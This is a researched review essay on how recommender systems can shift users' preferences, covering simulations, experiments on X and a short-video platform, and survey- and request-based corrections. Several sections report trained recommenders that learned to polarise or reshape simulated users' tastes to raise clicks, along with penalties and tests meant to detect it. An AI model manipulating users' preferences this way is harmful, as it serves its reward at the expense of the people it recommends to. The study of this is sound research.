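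They then trained populations of these programs, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation often became common, especially in large populations. Each program still learned only from its immediate reward, but selection favoured those that benefited from their own earlier cooperation. Q-learning, another standard method, also failed, even without selection. In three of five runs it ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time, because its successive moves tended to match and it credited the present move with the benefit of the last one.

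This matters because companies also select between recommenders. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that repeated retraining and tuning could push a system towards long-term influence on users, even if each model predicts only the next click. YouTube's language-model agents carry out this kind of selection quickly. The selection would favour taste-changing policies only if the trials ran long enough for the changed tastes to improve the policies' results.

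Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. In their simulation, showing a reader an article always increases her interest in similar ones, and readers return more often when the top article interests them more. Training with selection among 20 recommenders raised accuracy faster, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with selection caused more drift than equally accurate ones trained without it.

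A remedy called context swapping repeatedly moves each recommender to a different copy of the environment so that it can't benefit from its own earlier influence. It largely worked in the game, but not in the news simulation. The drift was built in, so the experiment shows only that changing the training method can increase it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested a recommender that plans ahead. It recommends 30 articles to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. A "strong left" user starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each article from the opposing side makes the user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a ceiling of 75%. Showing this user 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. If 10 right-wing articles were enough to reach the ceiling, showing those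 first and then 20 left-wing ones would get an average of 16.

The trained policy did much the same thing. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their leanings, the second quarter showing mostly right-wing articles, and the rest showing left-wing ones. For right-wing users, it reversed the order of the articles. It mostly recommended centrist articles to the centrist user, whom it could not polarise. The same three phases appeared with users who were not included in training.

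A crude alternative got about as much reward by recommending at random for the first ten articles and then sticking with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept producing the polarising policy when a safer one was nearly as good. It is also encouraging, because a company in that position could give up the polarising policy while losing little reward. The result shows that a planner can find and use a loop of this kind where one exists, but it isn't evidence that real readers react this way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the effect on studies in which opposing views increased polarisation, but they simplified it heavily.

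### Estimating the shift and penalising it

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before anyone uses it. The method starts with a log of the lists that users saw and the items they chose. A neural network estimates a user's preferences at the next step from her history. Nobody can observe those preferences directly, so a fixed choice model, a version of the Boltzmann formula, converts these estimates into predicted choices. Training then adjusts the network so that the predicted choices match the recorded ones more closely.

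To test a new recommender, the method generates a list of recommendations with it, simulates the user's choice from that list, adds the list and the choice to the user's history, and estimates the user's preferences again. Repeating this many times forecasts how preferences would change under a recommender that no real user has tried.

The next problem is to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues don't try to define a bad shift. They pick two "safe" ones and treat large departures from them as suspicious. One is no change at all, so that users keep their initial preferences. The other is the change that would happen with a recommender that picks items at random, which they call the natural preference shift. They then take the items that people chose under the new policy and work out how much people with the safe preferences would have valued them. The training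 objective adds everything up:

objective = value under current preferences + ν₁ × value under initial preferences + ν₂ × value under natural preferences

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ are both 1 in their experiments. In the gossip example, if a random feed would have left the viewer's tastes unchanged, each documentary is worth 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2. A gossip video is worth 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.9 even after she has come to like gossip, so a recommender trained on this objective would keep recommending documentaries.

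They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and most users start near 130°. At two other points, 80° and 270°, people choose less randomly, which makes them easier to satisfy. The users also tend to adopt tastes that suit the content they expect to see. These are the results when the recommenders could train directly on the simulated users:

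| Recommender | Value under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the planning recommender got the most engagement by moving nearly everyone's preferences to the same region of the circle. These users' eventual choices had slightly negative value by their original standards. The myopic recommender pushed preferences in the same direction, but less strongly. With the penalty, the planning recommender left users much closer to the safe preferences.

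The total rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but this is less impressive than it looks because only the penalised recommender was trained on that total. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which the paper describes as slight but few companies would accept willingly. Some of the lost engagement came from tastes that the recommender itself had created, so users might not miss it.

A real company would have to train on the estimated users. In that version the penalty still worked, with a true total of 15.52 against 3.36 without it. However, the unpenalised planner's estimated total was 7.17, more than twice the true figure, as one would expect from a policy that exploits errors in the world model it trains in. The estimates still ranked the policies correctly, so they are good enough for choosing between policies but not for judging how much harm one would do.

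If the choice model leaves out temptation, the penalty will preserve a bad habit the user already had. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues found that a wrong choice model did little damage in their tests, but they tried only one kind of error. They also acknowledge that they designed the environment so that a planner would manipulate people, and that real users are more complicated.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

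*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment on real users of one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. For about a week, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost stopped for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed.

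Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. During the campaign, the group with the boost spent 14.75% more time on the app in those early hours and 2.18% more time overall. Eight weeks later, their night-time use was still 3.6% higher, but the increase in total use had faded after about six weeks. People who never opened the app at night showed no effect.

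They favour the explanation that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content. Because it rarely showed them any, it collected little data that could correct the estimate. The campaign made it show them more, these users responded, and it changed their feeds. In support of this, they found lasting changes in what the platform recommended. In relative terms, the share of gaming videos rose by nearly 4% and that of videos about books fell by about 2.4%. In general, the categories that celebrity fans already watched gained the most. There was no gain for live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't rank.

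One short clip seems unlikely to have taught the recommender so much, since users without the boost already received about eight celebrity videos a day. Luo and colleagues also expected the largest changes among people who had been seeing a moderate amount of celebrity content. They report that pattern, but the differences between the groups aren't statistically significant. Alternatively, the reminders may somehow have kept people up, and the recommender may have adapted to the different things people watch late at night. Either way, a brief intervention had effects that outlasted it, and responses to it probably entered the data behind later recommendations.

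According to Luo and colleagues, the recommender detected an existing taste. The experiment is therefore evidence of a feedback loop, but much weaker evidence that anyone's preferences changed. It also didn't measure whether people were glad they had watched more, and the platform ran the campaign because it thought they might be better off sleeping.

### Political views on X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, asked people about their opinions directly. In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between a feed ordered by an algorithm and a chronological one containing only accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned active users in the United States to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. About a quarter of them had been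 using the chronological feed, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

Among the roughly 1,200 people who started with the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions. About 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 percentage points more likely to have a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant shift. Party identification and hostility towards the other party didn't change.

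Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The same index moved by 0.017 standard deviations, and not in the liberal direction. This group was three times as large, so the experiment would probably have detected a reversal of similar size.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, and people who switched to it began following more conservative activists. They still follow those accounts after the algorithm is turned off, so the activists' posts keep appearing in their chronological feed. This resembles the loop in an inferred reward, because the choices people make under one feed become the data that shapes the next.

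The explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from those who kept the default, and may react differently to the same posts. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but the adjustment can't account for unrecorded traits. Most participants also self-reported whether they had stuck to their assigned feed.

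The result helps make sense of earlier findings from Meta. Gauthier and colleagues recount that during the 2020 US election, researchers replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. People used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. That experiment only switched the algorithm off, which didn't change attitudes on X either, so it doesn't establish whether Meta's algorithm had already influenced anyone. Because the platforms differ, only an experiment that switched Meta's algorithm on for new users could settle the question.

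The short-video experiment and the one on X don't test an inferred reward or compare a recommender that plans ahead with one that doesn't. The short-video platform ranks items by predicted viewing time, likes and shares, weighted to reflect its business goals. X's algorithm favoured posts with about five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, but a system that considered only the next response could do the same. To test planning directly, researchers could give two randomly assigned groups of users recommenders that differ only in γ, then show both groups the same mix of items and compare their choices.

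### Good recommendations change tastes too

One could object that a good recommender is supposed to change people's tastes. Someone who lends a friend a first jazz record hopes to change what the friend listens to. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses maths exercises, which would be useless if it didn't change the students. Pinterest's method deliberately rewards recommendations that help people find new uses for the site.

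The objection is right about influence in general, and it rules out the simplest remedy, penalising every change in preferences. But it doesn't justify rewarding a system more for making people easier to please. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change users' preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. The first kind could still introduce people to jazz because they might like the record, but it would get no extra reward for making them more predictable listeners.

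A harder problem is that the rewards and probabilities in a model don't show whether a change is good or bad. If the videos in the gossip example were opera instead, the viewer would click on 10% of them at first and 70% after ten of them, and many people would say that the recommender had done her a favour, even though every reward and probability is the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues make this point about their own examples, and conclude that the right standard may depend on facts that aren't in the model.

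### Which influence is unwanted?

They compare eight possible standards and find a serious weakness in each. The table below applies five of the standards to 100 videos in the gossip example. It assumes that without the recommender, the viewer's feed would be half documentaries and half gossip.

| Whose judgement counts | Preferred feed | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | Gossip | Rewards the creation of tastes that are easy to satisfy |
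| Hers at the start | Documentaries | Holds her to old tastes |
| Hers at the end | Gossip | Accepts any change she ends up approving |
| The one she would have had without the recommender | Depends on how her tastes would have developed | Rules out improving on that development |
| Every one she might come to have | The equal split | Blocks almost any change |

The last row is the standard that Carroll, Foote and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. It allows a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as having no system. Compared with the equal split, more documentaries would make the gossip fan worse off and more gossip would make the documentary fan worse off, so neither change passes. The rule is very safe, but it would also have stopped the friend from lending the jazz record if the later jazz fan would have missed her old music.

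The natural shift, in the fourth row, is a more practical compromise, but someone has to decide whether "without the recommender" means random items, a chronological feed, a competitor's app or no app at all. On X, a chronological feed would be a poor baseline for anyone who already follows accounts the algorithm suggested. A random feed also influences users. In Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' simulation, it moved them towards the part of the circle opposite the one the other recommenders favoured. People's views might also have become more extreme without any recommender, in which case that change would count as acceptable under this standard.

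Another approach is to ask people about their meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences. For example, Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking Facebook users how many hours they would like to spend on the site over the next month, and adjusting their recommendations accordingly. A service could also ask people afterwards whether they approve of how their tastes have changed. This seems the most promising of the standards, because it can distinguish between the opera lover who is delighted with the change and the gossip fan who wishes she could stop.

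Whether users approve of a change in their preferences can depend on when they are asked. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health, so it keeps soothing them, and she ends up happily eating fast food. If asked afterwards, she would approve. Asking her beforehand as well would reveal the conflict, but people can't say what they think of a taste they haven't yet acquired. Some companies would also lose money if they respected the answers.

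It is hard to say when such influence counts as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues organise the existing definitions around incentive, intent, covertness and harm, but don't settle on one of their own. Covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of the influence, separates manipulation from persuasion, which people know about and accept. But hardly anyone knows how their feed works, so nearly every recommender is covert to some extent. There is no agreed way to measure intent yet, but under a definition that leaves it out, a harmful accident during random exploration could count as manipulation. Judging harm means deciding which changes in a person are for the worse, and people are unlikely to agree on that when the changes are political.

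A company doesn't need an agreed definition to check whether its recommender has an incentive to change users' tastes. It could train two copies of the recommender in the same simulator, one on users whose tastes respond to what they see and one on users whose tastes stay fixed. This is a practical version of Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, and any difference between the two policies would show where the first was exploiting its influence on users. The result would be only as reliable as the simulator's model of how tastes change, and Luo and colleagues' experiment shows how hard it is to tell from behaviour whether a user's taste has changed or the recommender has found a taste the user already had.

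## The gap between live feeds and stated preferences

Researchers can also ask people what they want and compare the answers with what their feeds select. Two detailed studies did this for X (formerly Twitter). X's feed ranks posts by predicted engagement, and there is no public evidence that it uses inverse reinforcement learning. The studies test whether people's behaviour reveals their preferences, which both engagement ranking and methods for inferring a reward assume. They don't test any of the methods for inferring a reward.

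### How X scores a post

X's main feed is called For You. As *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes, a model predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to or repost each candidate post. X then multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w_like × P(like) + w_reply × P(reply) + w_repost × P(repost) + …

In the formula Twitter made public in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply had a weight of 13.5, 27 times as much. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a reply has a weight of only 5 in the weights X published in August 2026.

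Suppose a user might see two posts, one that she would enjoy and one that would infuriate her. These are the scores from likes and replies alone, with made-up probabilities:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, 2023 weights | Score, August 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyable | 10% | 0.5% | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| Infuriating | 1% | 2% | 0.275 | 0.105 |

The infuriating post scores higher both times, although she is far less likely to like it. The formula has no term for the tone of a reply, so "this is a disgrace" adds as much to the score as "congratulations".

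X also subtracts points for predicted negative reactions. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists a weight of −43.2 for pressing "not interested". With the 2026 weights, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the user would press it lowers the infuriating post's score to 0.062, below the enjoyable one. An angry user who presses the button therefore has the opposite effect on the feed from one who argues.

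### Comparing values with feeds

For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 active X users in the United States in September and October 2024, matching the sample to national quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered a questionnaire about 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including caring, tradition and societal security. They also installed a browser extension that collected their For You feed and their Following feed, which contains posts from the accounts they follow.

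A language model scored the values each post expressed. People often disagree about which values a post expresses, so the researchers fine-tuned the model on human labels and adapted its scores to different readers. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes the training data, 32,370 labels that 1,079 people gave to 5,211 posts. The model's predictions matched a person's own labels better than other people's labels did.

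Epstein and colleagues then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to be promoted in For You. Posts about following rules, societal security and tradition were the most likely to be promoted, and posts about caring and dependability were the least likely. Finally, the researchers used a rank correlation to compare this order with each participant's ranking of the 19 values. The correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

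The average correlation was 0.302 for the values common in posts from followed accounts and −0.150 for the values that For You promoted. In rough terms, if two of the 19 values are picked at random, the one that matters more to the user is also more common in posts from followed accounts about 60% of the time, but For You promotes it more than the other only about 45% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

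The promotion figure was −0.229 for Democrats (about 42% of pairs) and −0.041 for Republicans (49%). A replication with a new sample gave −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans, so the result for Democrats looks reliable, while the one for Republicans is close to zero in both samples.

A negative correlation describes which posts the algorithm favours among those from accounts the user chose to follow. Those posts fit the user's values fairly well to begin with, so the algorithm's selection could still match those values, only less closely than the Following feed does. The correlation therefore doesn't show that For You mostly presents people with values they reject. The analysis also leaves out posts from strangers, which make up part of For You.

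The ranking of promoted values also appears to describe the sample as a whole, not each person's feed. If so, the study shows that X favours values such as tradition, which Democrats tend to rank lower than Republicans do, but not that the algorithm learned what each user dislikes and served more of it.

### Likes, reposts and angry replies

To explain the mismatch, Epstein and colleagues looked at what participants did on X in the 24 hours after the extension collected their feeds. They correlated people's values with the values in the posts they engaged with:

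| Type of engagement | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Likes | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Replies | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but this wasn't true of the posts they replied to. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, but X weighted them so heavily that they could still have strongly affected the ranking. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which Democrats argue with posts that offend their values, the algorithm counts the replies as interest, and the feed shows them more such posts.

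Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article about the study, reports that users engage more with content they disagree with. The table shows the opposite for likes and reposts, which made up more than 90% of interactions.

The evidence for the loop is thin. The analysis of personal engagement used 961 interactions from 149 people, and a 6.8% reply share would mean only about 65 replies. It measured the values in the posts people replied to, not whether the replies were angry. The replies came after the feeds were shown, so they can't have shaped those feeds, although they may reflect older habits. The factor of 27 comes from the 2023 code, while the data are from late 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that platforms change such weights often.

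Another explanation is that X has a lot of conservative content and many users who like it. Epstein and colleagues found that engagement across the whole platform fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. An algorithm that learned from everyone's likes would then promote posts that suit Republicans, even if no Democrat replied in anger. They acknowledge that their explanation still needs a causal test.

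### X's response

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied that the finding was "no longer true". In a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger) and that X had known about it. In July 2026, X gave the predictor "a 15x boost if it’s a friend’s post", which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

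Bier's admission is better evidence for the loop than anything in the study's engagement data, because he had access to X's internal measurements and little reason to admit the problem if it didn't exist. The study used feeds from almost two years earlier, so his admission doesn't contradict it.

The published code supports part of his account. Peter Mick, a user who reads X's code releases with the help of an AI model, reports that a reply between people who follow each other now has a weight of 20 (Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). Antipov gives an ordinary reply a weight of 5, so "15x" probably means that 15 points are added, making the weight four times as large.

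In the example above, this would raise an enjoyable post from a friend to 0.15, ahead of a stranger's infuriating post at 0.105. But the stranger's post would still outrank an enjoyable one from a newspaper that doesn't follow the user back, and an infuriating post from a friend would score 0.405. The change should make feeds friendlier, but it seems unlikely to remove nine-tenths of the ragebait on its own.

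Bier gave no data for that figure and didn't explain how X measured ragebait. Digital Trends' *X is teaching its AI algorithm something social networks once understood* noted that when X announced the change, it didn't disclose how strong the boost was or how it would judge success. Mick also describes a newer rule that would ignore predicted replies to posts labelled as fishing for them, though he couldn't confirm that X had switched it on. Repeating Epstein and colleagues' study with feeds from after July 2026 would be a fair test of both changes.

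### Asking about individual tweets

Someone who values caring above all else might still use X mainly for football scores. An earlier study, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), avoided this problem by asking people about the tweets themselves. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users, who took part 1,730 times in total. Each time, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown the participant and the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. The participant then saw all of these in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

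These are the differences between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the other political side | – | +0.24 |
| Whether the user wanted tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Of the political tweets that the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological timeline, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. The algorithm's tweets also made people feel worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side.

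Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly more than a plain list of recent tweets, a weak result for a system with so much data about them. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological list. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so this extra time was a poor guide to how much they wanted what they saw.

The algorithm probably did best on tweets that weren't about politics, since people rated its selection positively overall even though they rated the political tweets worse. Reading its selection made people angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also a little happier. These results suggest that the feed does more than provoke outrage.

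### Re-ranking by what users say

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third timeline. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets as 1 if she wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't. They kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. Compared with the algorithm's timeline, this one had less anger, more happiness and less hostility between political sides.

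Most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The re-ranked timeline also contained fewer tweets from political opponents, so a feed built this way could become an echo chamber. By contrast, Twitter's algorithm showed people more tweets from the other side than the chronological timeline did (16% of political tweets compared with 11%).

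A small change to the tie-breaking rule seemed to help. When several tweets had the same score, the researchers tried choosing the less hostile ones instead of picking at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. The rule has a lot of influence because there are only three possible scores, so ties are common.

The experiment is encouraging, but it is easier than the real task. The researchers already had an answer for every tweet they ranked, whereas a service would have to predict answers for thousands of tweets that nobody had asked the user about. Half the pool also came from the engagement algorithm, so people may have rejected their opponents' tweets because those tweets were rude, and might have welcomed politer ones.

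### Young adults and the news

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24. Each had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They engaged about as much with low-quality sources as with high-quality ones, but gave the high-quality sources significantly more coins.

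The study can't show how common such a gap is, because the researchers deliberately excluded people without one. The gap may also look more common than it is, because the test for it was easy to pass. Only four people failed, while 34 passed. People passed if they engaged with a low-quality type of post and then gave that type one coin or none. Splitting ten coins evenly among eight posts gives each 1.25, so one coin is close to an average level of interest and is weak evidence that someone wanted to avoid the content.

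In follow-up interviews, the participants built a news feed from 15 posts for one of three imaginary people, such as a young conservative. Their feeds favoured trustworthy sources and resembled a ranking by total engagement less than random orderings did. They were about as politically varied as the engagement ranking, so Kim and colleagues saw no sign of an echo chamber.

That seems to conflict with Milli and colleagues' result, but the tasks were very different. Kim and colleagues asked participants to choose posts for an imaginary user from a politically balanced set, while explaining their reasons to a researcher. Choosing for someone else was meant to stop participants from giving answers that made them look good. It may also have led them to choose what they thought a person ought to read, since most people are stricter about other people's reading than about their own.

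### How far to trust the answers

When asked what they want, people may describe the person they would like to be. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* distinguishes actual preferences from ideal ones, using the example of a reader who would ideally like well-researched political reporting but is drawn to clickbait. According to *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, most Americans say they want more accurate, nuanced and friendly content, though probably few people would tell a survey they want less of it.

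However, participants in Milli and colleagues' study rated the algorithm's angrier selection slightly higher overall and objected mainly to its political tweets. If their answers were only aspirations, they should have rejected the selection across the board. Perhaps people are especially reluctant to admit that they enjoy a political fight. It seems at least as likely that many of them join in without enjoying it.

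It would also be a mistake for a feed to remove every post that a user disagrees with. A user who argues with a politician's post may be doing so deliberately, because they think the argument is worth having, and may want to know what that politician says next. Epstein told 404 Media that he suspected many people want to see a range of views, though he had no data on it.

The samples are a further limitation. All three studies recruited people in the United States who were willing to install a browser extension or complete an online survey. Milli and colleagues' participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. They also rated every tweet, including ones they would normally scroll past, and some may have tired of the questions.

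None of the studies isolates the effect of the ranking formula. A For You feed differs from a chronological one in its engagement weights, but also in its filters, its posts from strangers and its rules for variety. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm changes which accounts people follow, so a chronological feed doesn't purely show what users chose either. X could settle the question by lowering the reply weight for a random group of users, changing nothing else, and asking everyone what they thought of their feeds.

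### Where the gap is largest

For tweets in general, the best available evidence shows hardly any gap, and the small difference favours the algorithm. Political tweets show a modest gap in the other direction, much smaller than the increase in anger. This suggests that people mind angry politics less than critics of social media might expect, or have got used to it. The gap for low-quality news may be large among young adults, but 20 people selected for having one can't show its size. These studies are also weak evidence about films, music or shopping, where researchers have tested most of the methods for inferring rewards.

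The type of behaviour matters as much as the subject of the post. On X, a reward inferred from likes and reposts would mostly favour posts that fit people's values. A reward inferred from replies as well, with equal weight, would be wrong most often about politics. Methods that learn from clicks or viewing time have the same problem, and they also lack the text of a reply, which could show whether the user was angry.

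## Correcting the reward with what users say

A commercial service can't ask its users about every post the way Milli and colleagues did, so it has to predict most of the answers and decide how much weight to give them relative to clicks and viewing time.

### From a survey answer to a ranking

Facebook asks some viewers of Reels, its short videos, "How well does this video match your interests?" They answer on a five-point scale. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), the question appears in the feed at random. If it appeared only after long views, the survey would miss the videos people left quickly.

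The next step is to predict how people who weren't surveyed would answer. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that does this, called the User True Interest Survey model. Because survey answers are extremely sparse, Meta adds a "perception layer" whose inputs include its recommender's existing predictions of users' behaviour. The layer can be trained on fairly few answers because it mainly has to learn how each predicted behaviour relates to interest. It might learn, for example, that sharing a video is a better sign of interest than watching it to the end.

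This design shares a drawback with click predictors. If people behave the same way towards a video they are glad they watched and one they regret, only the layer's other inputs can distinguish them.

Lakhani (2026), in *Meta’s New Reels Algorithm Prioritises “True Interest” Over Engagement*, reports that the survey model raised precision from 48.3% to 63.2%. Precision is the share of videos labelled as matching someone's interests that really do match them, presumably according to the survey. If so, the traditional signals were wrong about more than half of the videos they picked out. The new model is a useful improvement, but it is still wrong about more than a third, so the name "true interest" overstates its accuracy.

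Finally, the service combines the predicted answer with its engagement score:

total score = engagement score + w × predicted survey score

The weight w determines whether the survey changes anything. Here are two videos with made-up scores:

| Video | Engagement score | Predicted survey score | Total, w = 0.2 | Total, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank compilation | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
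| Pottery lesson | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

The pottery lesson ranks above the pranks once the weight w is above 0.375. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) note in *CTRL-Rec* that platforms typically choose such weights through live experiments. If a platform judges those experiments by engagement, it may settle on 0.2, and viewers will keep getting the pranks.

Meta reports that its model improved engagement, retention and satisfaction together. That's encouraging, but a company would also get results like this if it dropped every change that lowered engagement. The results don't show what Meta would do if people said they preferred the pottery lesson but spent less time on the app when they were shown it.

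What users are asked also matters. A video can match someone's interests perfectly even if it is the tenth she has watched without meaning to. Kleinberg and colleagues suggested asking users how long they had wanted to stay, which would reveal more about temptation.

### The people who don't answer

Most people ignore surveys, and those who answer may be unusual. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) estimates the resulting bias for a customer support service, using a model that predicts satisfaction from each session's transcript. The 537 sessions with a completed survey averaged 3.62 out of 5, and the 8,343 without one averaged 2.91. The average across all sessions was about 2.95, so the surveyed sessions overstated satisfaction by about two-thirds of a point. These figures depend on the model's predictions. For videos, surveys could easily understate satisfaction instead if annoyed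 viewers are keener to answer.

A standard correction gives more weight to answers from groups that rarely respond. Suppose a service surveys 1,000 heavy users, of whom 80% are satisfied and 10% answer, and 1,000 light users, of whom 40% are satisfied and 2% answer. It gets 100 answers from the first group and 20 from the second, and 73% of the 120 answers are positive. Counting each heavy user's answer 10 times and each light user's 50 times gives the correct figure of 60%.

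This correction works only if the people who answer are typical of their group. If satisfied light users answer more often than dissatisfied ones, the corrected figure will still be too high, and the company can't detect the error because it doesn't know how satisfied those who didn't answer were. According to Endigest, a service that summarises engineering posts by machine, Meta corrects for nonresponse, but the summary doesn't explain how.

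*SAQRec*, one of the comparison methods in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), fills in missing questionnaire answers with predictions. It has the same weakness, because the predictions are based on respondents' answers but applied to people who may have had a reason not to respond.

### Requests in plain language

A survey asks about videos that the service has already chosen. CTRL-Rec instead lets people type what they want to see, such as funny posts that aren't mean. It adds the request to the usual formula:

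score = engagement score + w × v(u, i, r)

Here v is an estimate of how satisfied user u would be with item i, given request r. A language model could estimate it by reading the request alongside a description of each item. But MovieLens contains about 87,000 films, so a single request would need 87,000 calls to the model, and a social network might need billions. Carroll and colleagues do the expensive work in advance:

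1. A language model invents requests that MovieLens users might make. They fall into ten categories and include passing moods, lasting rules and hopes for personal growth.
2. A second language model scores how well randomly chosen films fit these requests, which produces 220,000 training examples.
3. Training adjusts two embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. One handles the user and the request, and the other handles the film. Multiplying the two lists should reproduce the language model's score.
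4. The service calculates and stores the lists for all its films. When somebody types a request, it calculates one new list and multiplies it by the stored ones.

In symbols, v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i), where f and g are the two embedding models. If a request becomes (0.9, 0.1), a film stored as (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and one stored as (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18. Real lists are much longer, but the arithmetic is fast enough to run on the whole catalogue. Scoring the whole catalogue matters because most systems first cut it down to a small pool of candidates, and a request that only reordered that pool couldn't bring in a film the engagement model had left out.

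Carroll and colleagues got better results by ranking the films separately on each score and combining the two positions. In the user study, the weight on the request ranking, w, was 0.995. They describe the combination as an interpolation, so the engagement ranking presumably had a weight of 0.005. One place in the request ranking would then have counted as much as 199 places in the engagement ranking. The study therefore tested a feed dominated by the request, which is quite different from adding a small survey bonus.

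They first ran a simulation in which a language model tried to steer one MovieLens user's recommendations towards another's. Adding requests to ordinary genre and decade filters removed up to about 45% of the distance that the filters alone left. But the simulated user could see its target list, and real people rarely know so exactly what they're looking for.

The human study involved 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each spent eight minutes looking for films with filters alone and eight minutes with filters plus typed requests, in varying order. The first four rows of the table are averages on a seven-point scale.

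| Measure | Requests and filters | Filters only |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of control | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Effort | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Recommended films already watched | 5% | 15% |
| Recommended films marked "interested" | 16% | 14% |

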